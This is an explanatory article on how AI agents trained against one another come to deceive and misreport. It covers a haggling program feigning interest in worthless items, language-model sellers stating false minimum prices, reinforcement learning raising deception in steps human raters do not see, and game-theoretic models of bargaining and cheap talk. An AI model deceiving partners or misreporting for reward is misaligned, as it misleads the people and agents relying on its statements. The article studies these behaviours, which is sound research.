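# Deception and misreporting among AI agents trained against one another

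## What it means for trained agents to deceive one another

AI agents trained together, each to maximise its own reward, sometimes learn to mislead one another. One agent sends a message or makes an offer that leads another to form a false belief and act on it, and the first gets more reward than it would have by being honest. Training then makes the misleading behaviour more common. Researchers have studied this in bargaining games, poker, simulated markets and conversations between language models, mostly with small models and in artificial settings. The field borrows much of its vocabulary from the study of signalling in economics and biology.

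An early example is a program that learned to haggle. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had two players divide a small pool of books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each player knew only how many points the items were worth to itself. In one game, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The program would get five points for each hat and nothing for the other items. Its human partner would get one point for each book, two for each hat and two for the ball.

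The program first offered its partner the ball and asked for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to it. The partner refused. The program then asked for only the hats, and the partner accepted, which gave the program all ten points it could get and the partner six. Giving up the books looked like a concession, but it lost the program no points. A partner who knew the books were worthless to the program could have held out for one of the hats, which would have given the partner eight points and the program five.

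The rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does is its policy. Here the program observed its own item values and the conversation so far, and its actions were words. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, defines a policy as a probability for each available action in each situation, and reward as a single number that follows an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

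V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the haggling game the reward arrives once, at the end, as points. The truth of a message does not appear anywhere in the sum. With several agents present, each one's expected total also depends on the policies of all the others, so the best thing to say depends on who is listening and what they have learned. Chelărescu regards mixed-motive settings as the ones most open to deception. These are settings in which the agents' rewards neither coincide nor exactly cancel, and haggling is one of them, since both players get nothing if they fail to agree.

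The point values are private information, meaning that one agent knows them and the other does not. Misreporting means stating one's private information or preferences falsely, whatever the cause. The human partner in the example misreported by replying that the ball would bring no points when it was worth two. This counts as misreporting whether it was a tactic, a slip or a loose way of saying "not enough". Deception requires that the behaviour cause a false belief in another agent, and that training reinforced the behaviour, or the agent chose it, because it causes that belief. It does not require a false statement. The program asked for the books without ever claiming to value them.

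### With or without intention

In everyday use and in much of philosophy, a deceiver means to mislead. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call such accounts intentionalist, meaning that an agent deceives when it deliberately tries to make someone believe a falsehood. Applying this definition to software raises the disputed question of whether software has intentions.

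Biologists met the same difficulty with insects. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, point out that a definition requiring intentions would exclude this obvious case. Simply dropping intentions makes the definition too broad, because it then covers errors as well. Functional accounts use the history of the behaviour to distinguish deception from error. The false flash exists because it fools males, whereas a mistake may mislead others but does not exist for that reason.

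Chen and colleagues define AI deception functionally. A sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief differs from what the sender believes. To distinguish deception from error, they look for a signal that becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender rises, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. A single transcript cannot establish any of these, which is a reason for caution about striking examples such as the haggling program.

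There is also a way to put a number on how far a message misleads. Artiga and Paternotte set out a measure due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m,q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q)).

P(q) is the receiver's probability for q before the message, and P(q|m) is the probability after it. A message misinforms if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human partner saw a one-in-four chance that the books were worthless to the program before the opening offer and a one-in-eight chance after it. The books were in fact worthless to it, so the probability of the true state halved, and the offer carried log₂(½), or −1 bit, of information about that state.

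Skyrms also requires that the sender gain and the receiver lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject both conditions and require only that the behaviour have the function of misinforming. The difference matters in practice for trained agents, because a bluff that was rewarded during training may persist in a later setting where it gains the agent nothing, and it seems perverse to say that it has stopped being deceptive. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends the functional view to people and argues that they can deceive without intending to or even being aware of it. Park and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey also titled *AI Deception*, similarly count an AI system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. They do not strictly require that the system have the goal of doing so.

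The functional view suits experiments because a researcher can inspect rewards, count behaviours and ask what the receiver believed. Intention still matters for prediction, because an agent that works out what its partner believes could invent a new trick in a new situation, while an agent with a reinforced habit might only repeat the old one. The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart in language models, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes much of this difficulty to the fact that models' beliefs shift easily with context and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

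Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe a false proposition that the deceiver does not itself believe. An agent believes a proposition, in their sense, if it acts as though the proposition were true, so applying the definition does not require knowing what the agent is like inside. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adopt this definition and call it functional, although that label fits awkwardly with the requirement of intention. They favor it partly because it does not require lying. In their own research on a game character they built to mislead other language-model agents, 95.8% of successful deceptions worked by misdirection rather than fabrication.

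The proposition that the books were worth something to the program was false, since the program's input gave their value as zero. The program did not accept the proposition either, judging by how readily it gave all four books away. We can only guess whether the partner believed it, because nobody checked. Intention is even harder to establish. A reasonable test is whether the program would have asked for the books if asking could not have changed the partner's beliefs, but there is no record of anyone running this test. Before each message, this version of the program drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. It therefore did pick messages for their effect on what followed, including the partner's replies. But a crude habit of opening with a demand for nearly everything would have produced the same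 transcript. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", and reported numerous cases without giving a count. Their claim is plausible under the functional definition but remains open under Ward's.

### Learning together, and what selection acts on

The haggling program trained against a frozen model that imitated people, because updating both models had made their language drift away from English. Strictly, this was not co-training, which means training two or more agents in the same environment so that each one's behaviour affects what the others learn. Co-training commonly takes one of three forms.

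In self-play with shared weights, a single network plays both sides, facing its current self or earlier versions. The copies share weights but not observations, so in a card game an agent can mislead a copy of itself about the cards it holds. Every update changes the sender and the receiver together.

Separate learners each have their own weights and reward. Each learner's environment keeps changing because it includes another learner. Chelărescu notes that the usual guarantees for a single learning agent then no longer hold and that training can become unstable.

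In a population, many agents meet in changing pairs or groups, so a trick earns reward reliably only if it works on a range of partners. Varied partners also matter for testing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that an agent which does well among partners with similar objectives may not cope with hostile ones.

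Selection, meaning any process that makes better-rewarded behaviour more common, can act on different parts of such a system. It usually changes an agent's weights. After each negotiation, Lewis and colleagues compared the program's score with a running average, then updated the weights to make the words that preceded an above-average score more likely. Selection can also act on an agent's instructions while the weights stay fixed, if the instructions are repeatedly rewritten and the versions that score better are kept. This still changes the agent's policy, because the instructions help produce its behaviour. Developers and customers can also select among whole agents by copying the successful ones and dropping the rest, which can spread deception even if no individual agent learns anything.

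### Where a language model's deception comes from

The haggling program had learned from little besides a few thousand human negotiations. A modern language model has learned from far more data before it is trained against other agents, so if it bluffs after that training, it may well have already been bluffing.

Imitation is one source of deception. Chen and colleagues observe that internet text is full of propaganda and manipulative advertising, and that models absorb these strategies along with the language. Lewis and colleagues describe the negotiations they collected as generally honest, but even these came from people bargaining for points, and the partner's remark about the ball suggests that such people sometimes mislead.

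Instructions are another source of deception. *IB-RL* (2026), a method for training language models in strategic dialogue, uses the same game of dividing items. Its prompt tells the model to "open with a reasonable but favorable offer" and to "concede low-value items strategically". If a model with that prompt demands some worthless books and later gives them up, much of the tactic comes from the prompt rather than the reward, even though the prompt doesn't explicitly tell the model to feign interest. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived by default and did so more heavily when their instructions allowed it, though this did not help them strategically. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), instructing models to be truthful did not consistently reduce deception.

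Reward during training is the remaining source of deception, and the only one that supports the claim that training for results produced the behaviour. Evidence for that claim has to compare the same model under the same instructions before and after training. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports such a comparison. Models deceived in a role-playing task and an online shopping task before any training for success at them, and reinforcement learning for success then raised the rate to nearly 100% in every task. The paper's explanation is that human raters rarely inspect everything an agent did, so an agent can gain by taking steps the rater will not see. This is good evidence that reward amplifies existing deception, but weaker evidence that reward can create it. The evidence also concerns a human rater, whereas co-training would put another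 learner in that role.

A comparison of agents before and after training also has to hold the situation fixed. Chen and colleagues list conditions at deployment, such as gaps in supervision and pressure from the environment, that can bring out deception a model was already capable of. If these conditions differ between the two measurements, a change in the rate of deception may have little to do with the training.

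### Dispositions and capabilities

Selection can change how well an agent deceives and how readily it does so. Hammond and colleagues call skill at deceiving a capability and readiness to deceive a disposition, something like a character trait that affects how an agent pursues whatever goal it has. They suggest the two may be linked, since an agent might become more deceptive only after it can deceive reliably. An agent that seldom deceives may therefore be honest or merely bad at deceiving, and we can't tell which by counting its deceptions.

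They argue that human evolution plausibly favoured dishonesty, spite and other conflict-prone traits, and that competitive training could favour the same traits in machines, especially where developers select agents for beating others, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, or where the agents' objectives directly oppose each other. They are right to hedge with "plausible" and "could", because the step from human evolution to gradient descent is an analogy. They also say that rewarding cooperation in training should make cooperative dispositions more likely.

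They write more confidently about capabilities and can draw on experiments. Agents that exploit each other's weaknesses force each other to improve, and this kind of self-play helped produce superhuman Go players. They cite one study in which an agent with mixed motives learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

The nearest thing to a test of dispositions in language models that Hammond and colleagues report is a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which measured cooperation, not honesty. Populations of agents played a repeated social dilemma, and each new generation could inherit strategies that had succeeded in the last. Agents built on Claude kept cooperating at rates of around 80 to 90%. Those built on GPT-4 began near 70% and declined, and those built on Gemini often fell below 60%. Because the same selection had different results depending on the starting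 model, it would be premature to generalize about how competition affects language models. Hammond and colleagues list, among the questions still largely unanswered, whether agents rewarded for outdoing others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own score.

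## Why rewarding results favours false reports

An agent rewarded only for its own results can benefit from making false reports, whatever disposition it starts with. A single sale between one seller and one buyer shows why.

### One seller and a truthful buyer

A seller owns an object that costs it c to give up, and only the seller knows c. This cost is its reservation price, the lowest price it would accept. The object is worth v to the buyer, and v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the object and neither side gains. Suppose for now that the buyer always bids v.

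A seller that asks s makes a sale whenever v is above s, and its profit is then (s + v)/2 − c. Averaging over all the values the buyer might have gives an expected payoff of

U(s) = 1/4 + s/2 − c − 3s²/4 + cs.

The slope of this curve is (1 − s)/2 − (s − c). The first term is the gain from raising the ask slightly, which raises the price by half as much in the fraction 1 − s of games that end in a sale. The second term is the loss from buyers whose values lay just above the old ask, since each of those sales earned the seller s − c. When the seller asks exactly its cost, the lost sales would have earned it nothing, so the slope is (1 − c)/2. This is positive for every cost below 1, so a truthful ask is never the best one for the seller.

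The best ask is (1 + 2c)/3, where the slope reaches zero. For a seller with a cost of 0.2, that is about 0.47. Asking 0.2 sells the object in 80% of games at an average profit of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.16. Asking 0.47 sells it in only 53% of games, but at an average profit of 0.4, which raises the expected payoff to 0.213. The buyer's expected gain falls by more, from 0.16 to 0.071, so the two sides together are worse off.

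### One step of training

Lewis and colleagues trained their haggling program with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely after above-average rewards. The basic update is

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a),

where θ stands for the agent's weights, π(a) is the probability that its policy gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the step. The last term, ∇ log π(a), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely.

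The seller with a cost of 0.2 can now choose between only two asks, a truthful 0.2 and an inflated 0.47. Its policy has a single weight θ and picks the inflated ask with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Training starts at θ = 0, where the two asks are equally likely. The gradient term is then +½ for the inflated ask and −½ for the truthful one. The baseline is the average reward, 0.187. The inflated ask earns 0.027 more than this and the truthful ask 0.027 less. Multiplying each difference by its gradient term gives a positive number, so both asks push θ upward, by an average of 0.0133α over many games. With α = 10, θ moves to 0.133 and the probability of the inflated ask rises from 0.5 to 0.533. After about 25 such steps, that probability passes 0.9.

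Individual games can reward the truthful ask, because a buyer with a value of 0.3 accepts it and refuses the inflated one. Inflation earns more only on average, so a learner needs many games to discover its advantage.

Nothing in the update represents truth or falsehood. The cost enters only through the reward, where it is subtracted from the price. The same holds for much larger systems. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a language model to bargain over groceries. Its reward was the share of the available gains that it captured, or zero if there was no deal. Their more elaborate update ranked 16 attempts at the same negotiation against one another, but it too had no term for whether the model's statements were true.

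The truthful buyer has a close parallel in auctions. *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (2022) trained a bidder by policy gradient against a rival that always bid its true value. The trained bidder learned to bid less than the item was worth to it and came close to the most profitable strategy.

### When both sides adapt

A buyer that also learns will stop bidding its full value, because by the same reasoning it gains from bidding a little less. If bids are spread evenly up to some highest bid B, the seller's best ask is (B + 2c)/3. B is 1 when buyers bid their full value and falls when they bid less, which lowers the seller's best ask.

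Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, looked for an equilibrium of this game, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing its own policy alone. In the example used here, one such pair consists of straight lines:

seller's ask = 1/4 + 2c/3,
buyer's bid = 1/12 + 2v/3.

The highest bid under the buyer's rule is 3/4, and putting B = 3/4 into the formula for the best ask reproduces the seller's rule. These rules apply to sellers with costs below 3/4 and buyers with values above 1/4. The others never trade. The seller with a cost of 0.2 now asks 0.38, which is less than it asked of a truthful buyer but well above its cost.

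The two lines imply that a sale requires v to exceed c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.4 bids 0.35, so it fails to trade with our seller, although a price of 0.3 would have left both better off. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, puts the chance of a sale at 28%, although the buyer values the object more than the seller does in half of all pairings. The lost sales are mostly ones that would have produced small gains, so the expected joint gain is still 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%.

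Whether learners would arrive at these lines is a separate question. Crawford studies people playing an unfamiliar game, but his figures also apply when both sides adjust in large jumps. If each side prepares for a partner whose prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sale requires a gap of 1/2 between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, and only one pairing in eight ends in a sale. If each then prepares for a partner who has made that adjustment, the required gap drops to 1/6. Repeating the calculation, ignoring traders at the edges of the range, gives gaps of 5/18 and then 13/54, approaching 1/4.

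Gradient learners move in smaller steps, and there is no general guarantee that they settle anywhere, but results from auctions are encouraging. Rawat (2024), in *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, reports that self-play can reach an equilibrium in simple auctions. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) tries to explain why gradient learners so consistently end up near an equilibrium when the usual guarantees do not account for it. People seem to learn linear strategies too. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), the asks and bids of people who bargained for 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution.

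The game also has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, and in the worst, the traders lose all the gains from trade. For example, if the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, nothing ever sells, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. We therefore cannot predict from the incentives how much two learners will exaggerate, but we can predict that mutual truthfulness will not last if both keep learning, because each side gains by moving away from it.

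### Whether better rules would help

Splitting the difference is only one way to set a price, and it is natural to suspect that a cleverer rule would do better. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade. Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these assumptions:

- Each side knows only its own value, and the two values are statistically independent.
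- Each value can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Both take part voluntarily, so neither enters expecting to lose.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. In the example with values between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 to achieve this, as much as the total possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no procedure can do better than the straight-line equilibrium in this example, so 84% is the maximum.

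A designer can still get honest reports under the theorem by giving up some worthwhile trades. For example, a broker could ask both sides for their true values, approve a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and set the price at (v + c)/3 + 1/6. Each side then does best by reporting truthfully if it expects the other to do so. The outcome is the same as in the straight-line equilibrium because the broker's rule builds in the shading that the traders would otherwise do themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite rely on a general version of this argument, the revelation principle, by which any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an honest equivalent.

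The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. If the price is fixed at 2 and either side may refuse, every worthwhile trade happens and neither side has a reason to lie. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the traders are sufficiently risk-averse. That exception probably matters less for trained agents than for people, since an agent trained to maximise its average profit is risk-neutral by design.

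The theorem does not apply to the grocery negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues either, because the seller's and buyer's ranges never overlap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 would complete every sale, so private information need not prevent any trade. But the price in their game is the midpoint of the two offers, so a seller still profits from asking for more than its limit.

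### A high ask and a false claim

An ask of 0.47 from a seller with a cost of 0.2 is ordinary bargaining. The offer binds the seller, and buyers expect offers to exceed costs. In the straight-line equilibrium, anyone who knows the seller's rule and sees an ask of 0.383 can work out that the cost is 0.2. Such an ask creates no false belief, so it is not deception. It would be misreporting if the rules required the seller to state its cost, as the broker's rules do.

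The statement "I lose money on anything below 0.47" differs from a price because it is false, costs nothing to make, and helps the seller only if the buyer believes it and raises its bid. Policy-gradient training nevertheless treats the two the same way, since an above-average result makes the language model's whole reply more likely, words and numbers alike. If the claim persuades a buyer who was going to trade anyway to bid 0.1 more, the price rises by 0.05, and that gain helps reinforce the claim. A claim that persuades nobody can also become more common, simply because it accompanied a profitable ask. Under the functional definition, that claim would be false but not deceptive, since training did not reinforce it for misleading anyone. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the buyer would have bid differently without the claim.

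Miceli-Barone and colleagues found both flattering sales talk and false statements before any training. A seller built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could accept $1.29 for its product but offered it at $1.95, which it called a "fair price". That description was generous, but the seller said nothing about its costs that a buyer could call false. A seller built on Claude Opus 4.7 stated a specific minimum price about a dollar above its real one. A researcher who looked only at the final prices could not tell these two behaviours apart.

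### What the argument needs

The case for expecting false reports depends on four conditions, and it fails differently when each is missing.

**Private information.** If the buyer already knows that the object costs the seller 0.2, a false claim about the cost cannot change what the buyer believes. The seller may still ask for 0.47 and hold out, but both then know the size of the gain they are haggling over.

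**Diverging interests.** Suppose training rewards the seller with the joint gain, v − c, whenever a sale takes place. The truthful ask then earns 0.32 on average and the inflated one 0.284, so the update described earlier lowers the probability of the inflated ask from 0.5 to 0.478. Rewarding the seller with its own profit plus a fraction w of the buyer's gain has a weaker effect. If the buyer is truthful, the seller's expected reward rises with its ask at the truthful ask, with slope (1 − w)(1 − c)/2, for any w below 1. The seller exaggerates less than it would if rewarded only for its own profit, but it still earns more by asking somewhat above its cost.

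**A receiver who responds.** Rewarding results favours false reports only if the seller's report can change the price or the buyer's behaviour. If the price is fixed at 1/2 and each side only accepts or refuses, a seller with a cost of 0.2 gains nothing by pretending that its cost is 0.4, and it loses the sale if it pretends that its cost is 0.6. This arrangement keeps 75% of the possible gains in the example, less than the 84% that survives when both sides shade their prices. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, puts the loss at no more than half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If the buyer ignores the seller's messages, true and false claims earn the same, so training favours neither. The seller may still make false statements quite often, through habit or chance. How far a buyer should believe messages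 that cost nothing to send depends on how closely its interests match the seller's.

**No sufficient penalty.** The inflated ask earns the seller 0.053 more per game than the truthful one. Suppose the rules require the seller to ask its true cost, and an inspector checks one game in ten and fines any ask above cost. The fine has to exceed 0.53 to make the truthful ask more profitable, which is more than three times what a truthful seller earns in an average game. With a smaller fine, the seller still earns most by asking 0.47 and accepting the fines. A fine that grows with the exaggeration lowers the best ask gradually. An expected charge of 0.2 per unit of exaggeration lowers it to 0.33, and a charge of 0.4 lowers it to the true cost. Some auctions need no fine, because a bidder's report cannot change the price it pays if it wins.

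## What happens when the receiver learns too

A seller who claims to lose money at any price below 0.47 profits from the claim only while buyers bid more in response. Buyers who learn will find that the higher bids cost them money, and they will stop making them. The seller might then try a stronger claim, which works until buyers learn to discount that as well. How much the two sides can still communicate after many rounds depends mainly on how far their interests diverge.

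Real bargaining mixes such claims with binding price offers. To study the claims alone, economists use cheap-talk games, in which players send messages that bind nobody and cannot be checked. Sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

### The Crawford–Sobel game

The standard game of this kind comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender observes a fact about the world, called the state, and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action, which determines what both of them earn. In the most familiar version, the state θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an action a gives

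receiver's payoff = −(a − θ)²,
sender's payoff = −(a − θ − b)².

The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants the action to exceed the state by b, called the bias. An adviser who wants a client to invest a little more than suits the client is in roughly this position.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes every report. The sender then gets what it wants by adding 0.1 to the truth, reporting 0.6 when the state is 0.5. A receiver that learns will find that its actions are 0.1 too high and start subtracting 0.1 from each report, so the sender has to add 0.2 to get the same result. But the sender can't report anything above the top of the scale. At the start, it sends the highest possible report for every state above 0.9, and after one correction by the receiver, for every state above about 0.825. As the exaggeration grows, more states share the top report, and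 the receiver learns less from it.

Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. We can work out how many intervals there can be. On hearing which interval contains the state, the receiver does best to choose its midpoint. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, since otherwise senders with states close to the boundary would switch messages. The action it prefers, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between those midpoints. This happens only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4b. If the lowest interval has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2bN(N − 1). The total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so

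2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the sender can use at most two distinguishable messages. The cut between the intervals is at 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 to the low message and 0.65 to the high one. A sender whose state is 0.25 prefers an action of 0.35. It can exaggerate only by sending the high message, but 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so it sends the low message. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three messages, a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one.

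An equilibrium with a single interval is called babbling because its messages carry no information. The receiver ignores them and always chooses 0.5, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, even zero, so distrust can persist between two agents that would both gain from honest messages.

Learned distrust hurts both sides. In the equilibrium with two messages, the receiver's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling. Once the receiver has learned the sender's habits, its actions are neither too high nor too low on average, so exaggeration can no longer raise the average action. The sender's average loss is therefore the receiver's error plus b², or 0.041. An honest sender whom the receiver believed would lose only 0.01.

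More surprisingly, the receiver also did better at the start, when it was gullible, than in equilibrium. The sender misled it by up to 0.1 every time, but its average squared error was just under 0.01, less than a third of the 0.031 in equilibrium. It does not stay gullible, because subtracting 0.1 from each report reduces its error until the sender reacts. When the sender's bias b exceeds about 0.29, a receiver on an open-ended scale does better by ignoring the messages than by believing them.

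The sender in the two-message equilibrium doesn't have to say anything literally true. For example, it could report 0.9 for every state above 0.3. A receiver that knows this takes "0.9" to mean "above 0.3" and forms no false belief. The report is therefore false but not deceptive, much like the seller's high ask in the straight-line equilibrium.

### Two learners

Learners may never reach any of these equilibria. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated a sender and a receiver that both started out knowing nothing about the game. The game had six states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven actions. The sender kept a table of estimates of the expected payoff of each message in each state, and the receiver kept one for each action after each message. After every round, each agent moved the estimate for its latest choice a tenth of the way towards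 the payoff it had just received. The agents mostly chose the option with the highest estimate and tried alternatives at random less and less often.

This simple rule is enough to make a receiver discount inflated reports. Suppose the sender has been honest and now begins to overstate every state by one step, so that a report of 0.6 comes from a state of 0.4. The receiver's loss per trial from responding to that report with 0.6 rises from 0 to 0.04, and its loss from responding with 0.4 falls from 0.04 to 0. After about seven trials of each action, the receiver's estimates favour 0.4, even though it represents nothing about lying or about the sender.

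Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. In their main setup, every run settled, typically within a million rounds, and most settled at an equilibrium. The messages carried less information as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

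The agents did less well when the bias was small. With states 0.2 apart, full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, because overstating by a whole step would move the receiver's action too far. But the agents were fully honest only when the bias was close to zero. As it rose towards 0.1, they settled into less and less informative equilibria. More exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium, which suggests that the training procedure, not the conflict of interest, caused some of the information loss.

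In one variation of Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, and the sender earned more than under babbling. This should not happen at an equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore messages. They remark that the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions are responsible. This is the only result in their simulations that looks like lasting deception of a receiver that was free to learn.

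*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks, which are more complex than table-based learners with six states. It placed the game on a circle and measured the conflict of interest as the angle between the actions the two agents want, from 0° (the same action) to 180° (opposite actions). A circle has no highest report, so an agent can always exaggerate further, whereas on a line it eventually reaches the end. Condorelli and Furlan note that nobody has worked out the equilibria of this version. The outcome was still broadly similar, as information fell when the conflict grew and was negligible from 120° onwards.

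Noukhovitch and colleagues show that agents can learn to communicate despite some conflict of interest, although earlier attempts to get competing agents to do so through standard reinforcement learning had mostly failed. They selected the best training settings separately for each level of conflict, so their results are better evidence of how much communication can survive than of how much usually will. They also distinguish communication from manipulation, which matters because an informative message can still leave the receiver worse off if the receiver uses it in the way that suits the sender.

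### A receiver that is always up to date

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) model a sender that is a Q-learner, meaning it keeps a table of estimated payoffs, much as in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations. The receiver has a large advantage because it knows the sender's current policy at every moment, including how often the sender picks a message at random, and so does not have to learn by trial and error. It chooses the best action given that knowledge, but does not look ahead or try to train the sender. The model fits a large population of people who receive algorithmic advice and work out how the algorithm behaves faster than its behavior changes. The paper's main example is a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts.

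Calvano and colleagues prove that when both sides want the same thing, any stable outcome of learning is highly informative. They measure informativeness by how much the messages reduce the receiver's squared error, as a share of the error it would make without them. On this scale, babbling scores 0, full honesty scores 1, and the two-message equilibrium described above scores 0.63. In their baseline calibration, which has 21 states, every stable outcome scores at least 0.98, and this lower bound approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

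This holds even if the sender starts out babbling. Suppose that by chance it becomes slightly more likely to send a certain message when the state is 0.9. The receiver accounts for this and responds to the message with an action slightly above 0.5. That response is better for the sender when the state is 0.9 and worse when it is 0.1, so training makes the message more common in the first case and less common in the second. The difference grows until the message is informative about the state. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the final scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995.

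Scores stayed below 1 even in another 1,000 simulations that started from complete honesty, where they ranged from 0.985 to 0.997. The cause is exploration, the random choices a learner makes to discover what works. Suppose the true value is 0.9, and the sender is honest except that it picks a message at random in one round out of ten. Because the message "0.9" might be random, the receiver's best guess is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is too low. If the sender reports "0.95" instead, the same calculation gives 0.905, which is almost exactly right. An exaggerated report therefore earns a higher reward than an honest one, even though both sides do best when the receiver guesses the true value.

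The correction does not last. Once the sender reports a state of 0.9 as "0.95", that message no longer reliably indicates 0.95, so the receiver responds to it more cautiously, which encourages the sender to exaggerate more. The same cycle leads the sender to understate low states. States near either end of the range end up sharing messages, while states near the middle, where the receiver's caution makes little difference, keep separate ones.

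In the simulations, random messages eventually became too rare to make exaggeration profitable. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the sender learned to exaggerate early in training, when it was choosing almost at random, and then got stuck doing so. When they reduced the randomness very slowly, the sender nearly always became fully honest.

Outcomes change when the sender is biased, meaning that it wants higher actions than the receiver does. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states and little randomness remains, the sender never settles at any equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game. With 21 states, this result applies to any bias above 0.025. Their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, all fell into endless cycles.

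In a typical cycle, the sender uses one message for a group of high states and keeps the lower states almost fully distinct, but the messages for those lower states keep changing. A sender with a low state gains by using the message for a slightly higher one, because the receiver then chooses a slightly higher action. Once the receiver adjusts, the message is worth less to senders with the states it used to represent, so they switch to messages for higher states. Eventually, senders use the message that once stood for the lowest state almost only at random. The receiver then treats it as meaningless and responds with an action close to 0.5. Senders with states near the middle find that response attractive and begin to use the message, and the cycle continues. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

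The sender keeps inflating its messages and the receiver keeps correcting for it, yet both do better than in the best equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game. At any moment, most of the lower states have nearly distinct messages, and the receiver knows what each one means. The sender's exaggeration creates no lasting false belief and cannot raise the receiver's average action, so the sender gains only because the receiver is well informed.

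These cycles are hard to reconcile with the stable outcomes that Condorelli and Furlan report, since both papers cover biases large enough to make full honesty unstable. Condorelli and Furlan reduce exploration to zero over time, whereas Calvano and colleagues always keep a little. Calvano and colleagues' receiver also reacts at once instead of learning at the sender's pace. Either difference could explain the conflict. Condorelli and Furlan checked that their agents had little to gain by changing policy, so the agents had not just stopped experimenting too early. But an outcome can break down even when neither agent would gain by changing policy, if one of them keeps making small random departures from it. Calvano and colleagues prove that this happens with their fast receiver.

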